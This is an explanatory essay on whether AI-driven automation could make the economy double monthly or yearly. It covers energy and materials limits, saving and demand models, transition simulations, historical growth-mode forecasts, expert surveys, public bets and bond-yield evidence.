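An economy that doubled every month would also quickly run out of land for solar panels. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power. Binder's panels would have to cover 0.3% of all land to supply that much, and covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts takes log₂(6,000/18), or about 8.4, doublings, which would take less than nine months if power use doubled along with the economy.

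| World power supply | Land under panels | Doublings from today | Time at monthly doubling | Time at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 1.7% | 2.5 | 2.5 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 petawatt | 17% | 5.8 | 5.8 months | 5.8 years |
| 6 petawatts | 100% | 8.4 | 8.4 months | 8.4 years |

If solar panels doubled every month, they would cover all land after 8.4 doublings, and half of it would still be free one month before that. The practical limit would come earlier, because nobody would cover farms, forests and cities with panels. If only a tenth of the land were available, panels would fill it after five doublings. Covering every ocean with floating panels as well would add fewer than two doublings to the 8.4.

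Some materials would run short first. The perovskite layers contain iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would be used up at around 100 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and engineers might find a design without caesium. By the project's own figures, the system needs 0.88 million tonnes of copper per terawatt, so the 1,500 million tonnes in known resources would last until about 1.7 petawatts, when panels would cover a little over a quarter of the land. The copper would last longer if aluminium replaced some of it. Binder thinks copper would become scarce later, when panels covered most of the land.

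Heat sets a limit on other sources of energy, including nuclear fusion. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 18 terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to 0.035 watts per square metre, which is too little to matter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. An economy that ran on fusion would add as much heat as that doubling once it used about 2 petawatts, fewer than seven doublings from today's energy use. The oceans would delay most of the warming for years. Heat would therefore not stop a burst of growth that lasted a few months, but people would face the warming afterwards.

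Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. It still adds some where panels are darker than the ground. If desert sand reflects 30% of the light and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, about as much as it delivers in electricity. Over dark forest, the difference would be small.

Hanson expects that monthly doubling might last a year or so. If energy use grew in step with the whole economy, twelve doublings would require 74 petawatts, about twelve times the 6 petawatts that panels on all the Earth's land could supply. Output might grow faster than energy use, but not by much if most of it consisted of steel, aluminium and machines. A new automated sector that began with one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could double more than 22 times before it needed 6 petawatts. That would allow almost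 two years of monthly doubling, but for most of that time the sector would be too small to make the world economy double at the same rate.

According to the NASA study, one advantage of factories on the Moon was that they could add to world production without using more of the Earth's limited energy and resources. Even there, the designers planned for a factory to make one copy of itself a year.

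## Simulations: saving, spending and the transition from today's economy

The fastest growth rates in the input-output and engineering estimates assume that owners reinvest everything their machines produce. Real owners would also want houses, holidays and medical care. When machines do all the work, output grows at sA − δ, where s is the saving rate, A is the productivity of capital and δ is the depreciation rate. Doubling A therefore doesn't raise growth if owners halve s. Some economists have therefore built models in which saving depends on people's choices and incomes. Others have simulated how today's industries could shift to mostly building more industry.

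### How much people choose to save

The standard theory of saving comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published it in 1928. Suppose an owner can either consume one more unit of output or turn it into another machine, which would yield A − δ a year after wear. There are two reasons to consume it now. People generally prefer to have things sooner, and time preference, or ρ, is the yearly rate at which they discount later consumption. An owner who expects to grow richer will also value an extra unit more now than later.

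The number η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. It is the percentage by which the value of one more unit declines when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 1, people who consume twice as much value an extra unit half as much. If η is 2, they value it a quarter as much. When consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit falls by ηg a year. Owners save just enough that the return makes up for this fall and for their time preference:

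A − δ = ρ + ηg, so g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh derive this growth rate for an economy in which machines do all the work. Growth also equals sA − δ, so the saving rate must be (g + δ)/A.

Suppose A is 0.5, which means that capital produces its own value in two years. With depreciation of 10%, time preference of 4% and η at 2,

g = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18 per year

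s = (0.18 + 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.56

Owners invest 56% of output, which grows by 18% a year and doubles in just under four years. If they reinvested all of it, output would double in 21 months.

Monthly doubling requires g to be 8.3. With η at 2, A must then be 2 × 8.3 + 0.04 + 0.10, or about 17. That is twice what an economy needs if it reinvests everything, so capital has to produce its own value in about three weeks instead of six.

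| η | Growth if A is 0.5 (per year) | Share of output invested | A needed for monthly doubling | Payback time at that A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 92% | 8.5 | 43 days |
| 1.35 | 0.27 | 73% | 11.4 | 32 days |
| 2 | 0.18 | 56% | 16.8 | 22 days |
| 3 | 0.12 | 44% | 25.1 | 15 days |

Under this rule, people always consume some of the gain, but the amount depends on η. When A is very large, the saving rate is close to 1/η. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the estimates of η suited to this problem run from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. All this evidence comes from economies where consumption grows by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether people would behave the same way if their incomes doubled every year or two.

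Time preference could also be higher than 4%. People who feared that war or an AI disaster might destroy their investments would have less reason to save. If they thought the yearly risk was 10%, growth in the example would fall from 18% to 13%.

Binder applied the Ramsey rule to the American input-output figures, using the von Neumann growth rate in place of A − δ. At emergency use, after all deductions, consumption lowers growth from 0.59 per year to 0.32, a doubling every 2.2 years. If the machines never stopped, consumption would lower growth from 0.95 per year to 0.57, a doubling every 1.2 years.

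Binder offers these figures only as an illustration, because the rule describes a single planner in an isolated economy. Firms compete for market share and countries for power, and when returns are high, anyone who saves more soon overtakes the rest. Two countries might start out equal, each able to grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other grows half as fast because it saves less, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

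This is a good reason to think saving could exceed what households would choose, and Soviet planners did hold consumption down for decades. But even China invests only about two fifths of its output. Competition would have to push saving well above that share to bring growth close to Binder's maximum rates.

### Where the savings come from

Ramsey's planner owns everything, so the split of income between wages and profit makes no difference. In a real economy the split matters a great deal, because automation moves income from workers to owners, and the two groups save different shares of their income.

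*Saving for the Machines* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) simulates an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that growth reaches 11.7% a year when households choose how much to save, but only 2.2% with the same technology when saving stays at 23%, the model's figure for the United States in 2025.

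El Financiero's *La factura anticipada* (2026), which dates the 11.7% to 2045, explains that households in this model go on reinvesting about the same fraction of their capital income as now, without becoming more patient. Total saving has to rise above 50% of GDP because capital income becomes a much larger share of all income. For example, if owners save 55% of their capital income and workers save nothing, total saving is 22% of GDP when capital income is 40% of all income, and about 50% when it is 90%.

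A simple AK model produces nearly the same gap. With A at 0.35 and depreciation at 6%, growth is 11.5% a year if people save half of output and 2% if they save 23%. The gap therefore arises in any model where growth comes from accumulating machines. Whether saving would rise depends on what the model assumes about households.

Interest rates have to be very high to persuade people to postpone so much consumption. In the simulations, news of the coming automation doesn't change short-term rates, because the stock of machines has not changed yet, but it raises ten-year real interest rates by 4 to 8.5 percentage points and thirty-year rates by 14 to 28. Actual yields have not moved this way. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.77% after inflation on October 20, 2026, and since March thirty-year yields had risen by much less than two-year yields. Fernández-Villaverde concludes that anyone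 who believes in transformative AI disagrees with the bond market. Bond prices show only what investors think is likely, and investors could be wrong.

AI investment is also still small by this standard. El Financiero puts capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $780 billion in 2026, up from $412 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of American GDP, whereas the simulated economy has to raise investment by more than a quarter of GDP.

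Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines can pay for all further automation. They assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income and find that automation can increase the funds available for more automation even when it lowers output. Suppose ordinary capital earns a third of all income, and machine workers earn a tenth of the rest. If the owners of both save half their income, they can invest 20% of output. If machine workers' part rises to four tenths, owners save 30% of output, so they could invest more than before even if output fell by a tenth.

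The model's structure therefore allows owners to pay for automation by themselves while people still do much of the work. It also allows machines to do nearly all the work while further automation still needs workers' savings. Whether a particular economy reaches breakaway depends on how much owners save and what the next round of automation costs.

Automation can also shrink the capital stock. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy in which people work when young, save part of their wages, and consume everything when old. Some of the young write software. When software begins to last longer, demand for programmers rises, and savings from their higher wages add to the capital stock. But old code accumulates and does work that new programmers would have done. Wages fall, and the young save less, which leaves less capital for the next generation.

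Imas reports one of these simulations in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* With a low saving rate of 0.2, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. With a saving rate of 0.85, people are permanently better off.

Benzell and Fernández-Villaverde reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different people the savers. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, owners reinvest much of their income, so a shift from wages to profits raises saving. In Benzell's, the owners are retired and spend all they have, so the same shift lowers saving. Under full automation, the young in Benzell's model would have no wages and therefore nothing to invest.

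In practice, wealthy people leave bequests, and companies and pension funds reinvest profits. Each period in Benzell's model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments plenty of time to respond. The model is useful for showing what could go wrong in a slow transition that relies on workers' savings, but it poorly describes an economy whose owners compete to build more machines.

### Who would buy the output

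If machines take people's jobs, those people may be unable to buy what the machines make. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, illustrates this with an island where a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200, so most of that capacity goes unused.

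In Imas's model, people buy a basic amount whatever they earn, and spend part of their income on top of that. If firms produce only what people buy, then

output = basic consumption / (1 − share of income spent)

At first workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of it, while owners receive 40% and spend 20%. Together they spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of all income. With basic consumption of 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. Automation then cuts workers' share of income to 5%, which lowers the fraction of income spent to 0.235. Goods become 30% cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so basic consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

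Imas thinks labour's share would have to fall a long way before output shrank. Whether this is true depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. With basic consumption at 40, output drops as soon as labour's share goes below 57%. If cheap goods and new products slightly more than doubled basic consumption, output would not fall even if labour's share were 5%.

The calculation also leaves out investment. Owners who have enough fish can buy machines, which also creates demand. When Imas adds investment to the model, it can fill the gap in demand if interest rates fall far enough to make investing worthwhile. In the example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which Imas considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable uses for capital.

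But full automation would create such uses. In the Ramsey example, owners choose to invest 56% of output because capital earns 40% a year. A slump of this kind happens when the return on investment is too low, so the objection is weak against an economy in which machines quickly reproduce themselves and the return is very high. It is stronger against partial automation, which could take away wages without making capital much more productive.

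Owners who already had everything they wanted might still see little point in investing, which the Ramsey rule can represent with a high η. If η were 10 in the earlier example, growth would be 3.6% a year instead of 18%. Even so, no goods would go unsold, because owners would be choosing to consume more of their output now.

Imas doubts that people will run out of things to want, because past generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. Political pressure would probably also lead to redistribution before output shrank. Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably would not reverse it, and favours a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend. Such a fund would give people money to spend and keep the capital invested.

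Central banks can help too. In a model by Fornaro and a co-author, AI causes a slump because workers spend more of their income than owners do, but lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom. In Patria.cz's *Monetární i fiskální politika budou muset reagovat na důsledky umělé inteligence*, firms' investment supports demand at first, and consumption follows. Later, weak spending by workers might push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks cannot easily cut rates that far.

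At the start of an AI boom, too much demand may be the more immediate problem. In *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) estimated a model in which companies invest heavily before the new technology makes them more productive, which pushes up inflation. Companies are willing to pay for this investment. In the paper's data on American bank loans, investment credit to firms in industries supplying the AI buildout has grown about 6% more since early 2023 than credit to other borrowers at the same bank, even though the interest rates on these firms' loans rose 0.4 percentage points more.

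### From today's industries to fast growth

Plentiful savings would not make an economy grow quickly at once, because today's industries mostly make things for people to consume. Binder studied this transition, beginning with a simple case. Investors put a fraction f of GDP each year into a new sector that runs without people and reinvests everything it makes. Let r be the rate at which this sector can grow by itself, and c the capital it needs per unit of yearly output. Its output matches the whole of the old economy's after

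t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rc/f) years

Americans invest about 13% of GDP in buildings, equipment and other physical capital. Binder estimates that total output would double in about five years if all of that went into the new sector, and in about twelve if only 0.1% of GDP did. Investing 130 times less would delay the doubling by only about seven years, because the sector's own growth soon matters far more than outside investment.

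If the new sector could double every month, as Hanson suggests, 0.1% of GDP would be enough for it to match the old economy in about ten months. That calculation assumes the sector can buy whatever it needs from outside, but the old economy makes too few machine tools and too little steel for such an expansion.

Binder's fuller model accounts for this by following 71 American industries. In the model, robots and AI can do every job from the first day, but production methods stay the same. A planner decides which industries to expand, while households go on consuming at least as much as they do today. Whether the planner ultimately wants more electricity or more shoes, the best plan over a long period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best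 to get on the motorway early, even if it is not on the direct route.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of either today. Energy output takes longest to double, because the economy already uses a lot of energy, which leaves fewer spare resources to redirect, and because power stations need a great deal of capital. Everything else depends on energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table assumes round-the-clock work.

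| Share of output saved | Wait before new capital starts work | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| No upper limit | 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Up to 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Up to 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Up to 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Up to 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
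| Up to 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Up to 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

The first doubling is slow because the economy has to build machine factories before it can build much else. It already has them by the second doubling. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the factories that could turn the extra savings into equipment don't exist yet. Demolishing houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

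Any economy that begins with few machine factories would start slowly, but how long the slow start lasts depends on the chosen parameters. If machines run only their current hours, for instance, the first doubling takes 4.3 years instead of 2.4, even with no wait for new capital.

Real investors would lack the planner's foresight, and Binder accepts that they might hesitate or that early robot crews might build slowly. But full automation will probably arrive gradually, so the economy might already have shifted towards machinery by the time it is complete. The model leaves out improvements in technology, which could shorten the later doublings considerably. Some initial delay would remain, because today's factories would still have to make the first new machines.

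### Scenarios to 2030

Binder's simulation begins when machines can already do every job. GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, also simulates the transition to that point. Spending on computing and research determines how many tasks AI can do, and a planner chooses how much to invest, with extra costs for expanding too quickly. Investment can therefore surge before the automation it pays for. This result follows from the model's structure, but the timing depends on how much computing the user assumes full automation requires.

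In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios that run only to 2030, and they attach no probabilities to them. In their model, AI can do cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, but robotics does not advance. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and displaced workers take time to find jobs elsewhere.

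| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that involve AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Part of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
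| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model's structure makes output rise, income shift towards capital, and employment move out of cognitive occupations in all three scenarios. The growth rates depend mostly on the first three rows of the table, which are assumptions about AI in 2030. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect AI to do. When they ran the answers through the model, the median growth rate was 5.3%.

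Even the 15.4% annual growth comes from software spreading through office work, not from machines making machines. It would fade once AI had taken over that work and stopped getting better at it. The model therefore can't show how fast an economy of robot factories would grow. Automated research also adds little, because physical tasks still hold it back. In the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030.

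Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the gross return to capital brings in 3% more capital, without modelling saving. That is more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide, but they point out that investors worldwide can fund AI data centres, which take only a year or two to build. If a 1% rise in the return brought in only 1% more capital, AI would add 21% to GDP in the extreme scenario instead of 32%, and average wages would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

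The Ramsey rule suggests that raising the money could be harder than Korinek and colleagues assume. If consumption grew as fast as GDP, at 15.4% a year, savers with η at 2 and a time preference of 4% would want a return of 0.04 + 2 × 0.154, or about 35% a year. With η at 1, they would want about 19%, but in the extreme scenario they get 8.3%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that linking the return on capital to growth could raise that return substantially, and they plan to add the link to a later version.

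## Forecasts: past accelerations, expert surveys and wagers

Growth models and engineering estimates show how fast an economy could grow under stated conditions, but not whether or when those conditions will hold. Forecasters have approached that question more directly by extrapolating from past accelerations, surveying experts, placing bets or examining the prices of long-term bonds.

### Hanson's three speeds of growth

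Hanson had a historical reason to expect monthly doubling long before he wrote about factories. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population estimates. Hanson saw three long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

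| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

If the next speed-up is 60-fold, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to three months. If it is 250-fold, it will fall to about three weeks. Monthly doubling lies inside that range, towards the fast end.

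Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay uses the same two ratios but gives a range of a week to a month. A shorter starting doubling time would explain the difference. In the version of the model that Hanson preferred in 1998, industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world grows more slowly only because the change from farming is still incomplete. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and 60 gives nine days and five and a half weeks. But fifteen years is the safer starting point, because the 1998 version also implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year by 2020, faster than it has grown.

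Hanson predicts the date by assuming that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has already had more than farming or foraging, so the next era is overdue. Before humans appeared, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about 16 times, and if industry also lasts for about 16 doublings, the next era begins around 2075. Different versions of the 1998 calculation gave dates from 1963 to 2162. If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

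### Two ratios and some poor data

The predicted speed depends on two ratios, and the older one is very uncertain. Hanson's figure for foragers assumes their population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years. If that growth took only 200,000 years, their population doubled every 23,000 years, farming sped up growth 26-fold, and the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of seven months instead of three weeks.

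Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, another blog post, that data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He uses archaeological evidence to test his model. Many archaeologists once believed that human behaviour leapt forward 50,000 years ago, which should not have happened if foraging was a single era of steady growth. Newer finds suggest gradual change. For example, hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. These finds count against a sudden leap, but they would fit just as well with growth that sped up smoothly.

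Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted in 1900. One version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because its transition to industry came more than forty years later than the full data suggest. Hanson concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates. The test covers a century within the industrial era, so it cannot show whether the model would have predicted a new era.

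The main alternative to dividing past growth into separate eras is to see it as one smooth acceleration. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* also uses De Long's estimates, and lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0.

| Year the doubling ended | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
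| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doublings get shorter over many centuries, with no obvious break between farming and industry. David Roodman, who modelled this pattern for Open Philanthropy, makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady, as within one of Hanson's eras. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that a B between 0.5 and 0.75 fits the long-run data, which means each doubling takes 30 to 40% less time than the last.

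If that trend resumed today from a doubling time of fifteen years, output would be doubling every month after 10 to 15 more doublings, which would take roughly 37 to 51 years. People would have plenty of warning, because doublings that took ten years, then seven, then five would come first. In Hanson's model, by contrast, growth looks normal until a few years before the change.

The trend has not held since the middle of the twentieth century, as the last rows of the table show. Davidson, in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, attributes this to the fall in birth rates that came with industrial wealth, a fall that machine labour could make up for. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but thinks nobody can be sure that this one will.

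Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questions whether growth accelerated smoothly. Historians have inferred ancient output from rough guesses about population, which cannot establish that the growth rate rose with output before the Industrial Revolution. The criticism is sound, and it also weakens Hanson's model. It leaves the Industrial Revolution as the only well-documented acceleration, which shows that growth can speed up enormously but gives little idea of how much faster it might get next time.

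Hanson never claimed much precision. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list, put the next doubling time between one month and four years, starting within "the next 50 years or so". Three months later, in *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he gave the argument "substantial credence" but added that it left a lot of uncertainty. That year he also tried a different method, extending a two-century rise in saving, which put very fast growth near 2150. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this was especially problematic because it relied on about three data points, Hanson agreed.

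Hanson's paper on growth modes reported that several observers expected computers to replace most human labour, possibly in the mid-2020s, and that output might then double in "a year or so". That date has now passed, and neither has happened. The forecast about AI was wrong, but the forecast about growth is still untested because it depended on computers first replacing most human labour.

### What experts expect

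In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked four groups how AI would change the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected usable answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

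For the growth question, people forecast the "annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product (GDP)" of the United States over two five-year periods. They first gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots in advanced factories can do every task that requires the highest levels of dexterity. The table gives the median forecasts.

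| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters 12.6%. If it happens, economists expect growth of only 3.5% a year, even though by the late 2040s robots would have been able to do all factory work for at least fifteen years. In Binder's simulations of an automated economy, by contrast, even the slowest case doubles output in under seven years, which is growth of more than 10% a year.

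Part of the gap may come from the wording of the scenario, which requires that the computing needed for a task cost no more than a person's pay but sets no limit on the price of a robot. Most of the gap comes from expectations of slow adoption. The economists' most common reason for modest forecasts was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips.

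Forecasts varied considerably around the medians, especially among people who work on AI. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues calculate that experts disagree mainly about how capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely did not expect it to produce faster growth by 2030 than other economists did. Their median forecast was 3.3%, against 3.5% for the others.

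The survey is better evidence of ordinary professional opinion than of the chance of an extreme outcome. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got 121 usable responses. They also treated growth forecasts above 30% as possible typing errors and asked the experts to check them. That is sensible in a survey about GDP, but it would also have flagged any forecast of monthly doubling, which is annual growth of 409,500%.

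People who have closely studied explosive growth also disagree. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65% once AI does the vast majority of present human tasks. Matt Clancy, the other participant, put it at 10 to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the low end of what counts as explosive.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

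Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than the survey's medians. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, who described the island of fish and coconuts, collect such forecasts and argue against them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026).

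They accept the theory. A textbook growth model produces explosive growth once capital can replace labour, and they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. Their claim is about the next 10 to 15 years, for which they consider growth of 4 or 5% a reasonable baseline and more than 10% extremely unlikely. They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once:

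1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, rather than on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The second condition concerns bottleneck tasks, and the third concerns the demand problem that Imas had already modelled. The fifth is stronger than necessary, because output in an AK economy can double every year without better technology if machines reproduce quickly enough. Research matters more if automation is only partial or if machines take years to pay for themselves.

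Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how rich people will be in fifteen years before choosing a growth rate. Incomes would double in that time with growth of only 4.7% a year, and rise tenfold with 16.6%. The same arithmetic shows why the first condition matters so much. The table shows the yearly growth that AI alone would produce if it eventually raised output by a given multiple and the gain arrived evenly while firms adopted it.

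| Eventual gain in output | Adopted over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 15% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 4-fold | 32% | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| 10-fold | 58% | 17% | 5.9% |

If firms took forty years to adopt a technology that made everybody four times richer, growth would hardly look explosive. AI adoption has been very uneven so far. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of American working hours in late 2024. By 2025, 78.5% of software developers in one large survey were using AI in their work. People who work among developers could easily overestimate how fast everyone else is adopting it, and Moll and Imas think this is the main reason for the industry's high forecasts.

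The strongest counterargument is that existing firms need not adopt anything if new ones can replace them. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity partly because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. A company that starts with robots would avoid that work. In Binder's calculation of an automated sector growing beside the old economy, outside investment made little difference because the sector mostly paid for its own growth. A few enthusiastic investors could therefore be enough, even if many firms hesitated.

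This argument works only if the new sector can run almost entirely without people and can get land, permits and power connections. Until it can, its managers need the same customers, suppliers and regulators as everyone else. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt double-digit growth by the early 2030s, but a weaker reason to doubt it after full automation.

Cyberattacks would slow growth in a different way, by destroying or disabling existing capital. In the formula for growth in an automated economy, sA − δ, these losses add to depreciation, δ. If attacks destroyed 5% of all capital every year, an economy that would have doubled in twelve months would take thirteen, and one growing by 15% a year would slow to 10%. Even heavy losses would therefore barely affect an economy like the one Hanson describes, but they could keep a partly automated economy below the growth rates Amodei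 expects.

Attacks could do more damage by disabling machines without destroying them. If a fifth of all machines were out of action at any given time, an economy that would otherwise double in twelve months would take about fifteen. Fear of attacks might also lead firms to keep people in charge of systems that could run alone, which would slow adoption.

### Betting on 15%

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the agreement, reached in August on the social network X. The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. That peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The bettors also agreed to count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

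The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side would break even on average with a 20% chance of winning. They probably think their chance is higher, because if they win, they will live in a much richer country, where an extra dollar matters less to them.

The group seems to have grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites the economist Arnold Kling's description, in which Moll now risks $80,000 to win $20,000 and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined the fast-growth side. Robin Hanson is on the other side. This is consistent with his forecast, because he expects monthly doubling at some point in roughly the next century and has never tied it to the next seven years.

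An earlier bet sets a higher threshold but allows more time. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by January 2043. Ted Sanders took the other side, also at four to one. Including energy is useful because an economy of machines making machines would use far more of it, even if GDP did not capture the growth.

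These odds show only what a few well-informed people will risk, because there are too few bettors to make a market. The bets also concern much slower growth than Hanson describes. At 15% a year, output takes five years to double. A win for the fast-growth side in 2033 would show that AI can push growth far above its historical range, but monthly doubling would still require a continuous growth rate about sixty times as high.

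### What bond prices imply

Bonds provide a much larger market in expectations about growth. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, so lenders should demand higher interest. Under the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + ηg

With time preference ρ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. That is close to the 2.77% yield, after inflation, on ten-year American government bonds in October 2026.

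Suppose investors expect growth to stay at 2% until the end of 2033, and then either remain there or jump to 15%. The table applies the rule to bonds bought at the end of 2026, for different probabilities that investors might assign to the jump.

| Chance of 15% growth after 2033 | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
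| Certain | 6.9% | 13.0% |

Yields rise slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more likely, because a bond's price is an average over both possibilities and the bond is worth much more to its owner if growth stays low. Present yields are therefore strong evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect explosive growth. But a 20% chance of it would add only about 0.7 percentage points to yields, and inflation risk, government borrowing and central banks can easily move them by that much, so present yields are weak evidence against such a chance.

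Low yields also suggest that investors do not expect an AI catastrophe soon. People who thought they might not live to spend their savings would save less, which would raise interest rates.

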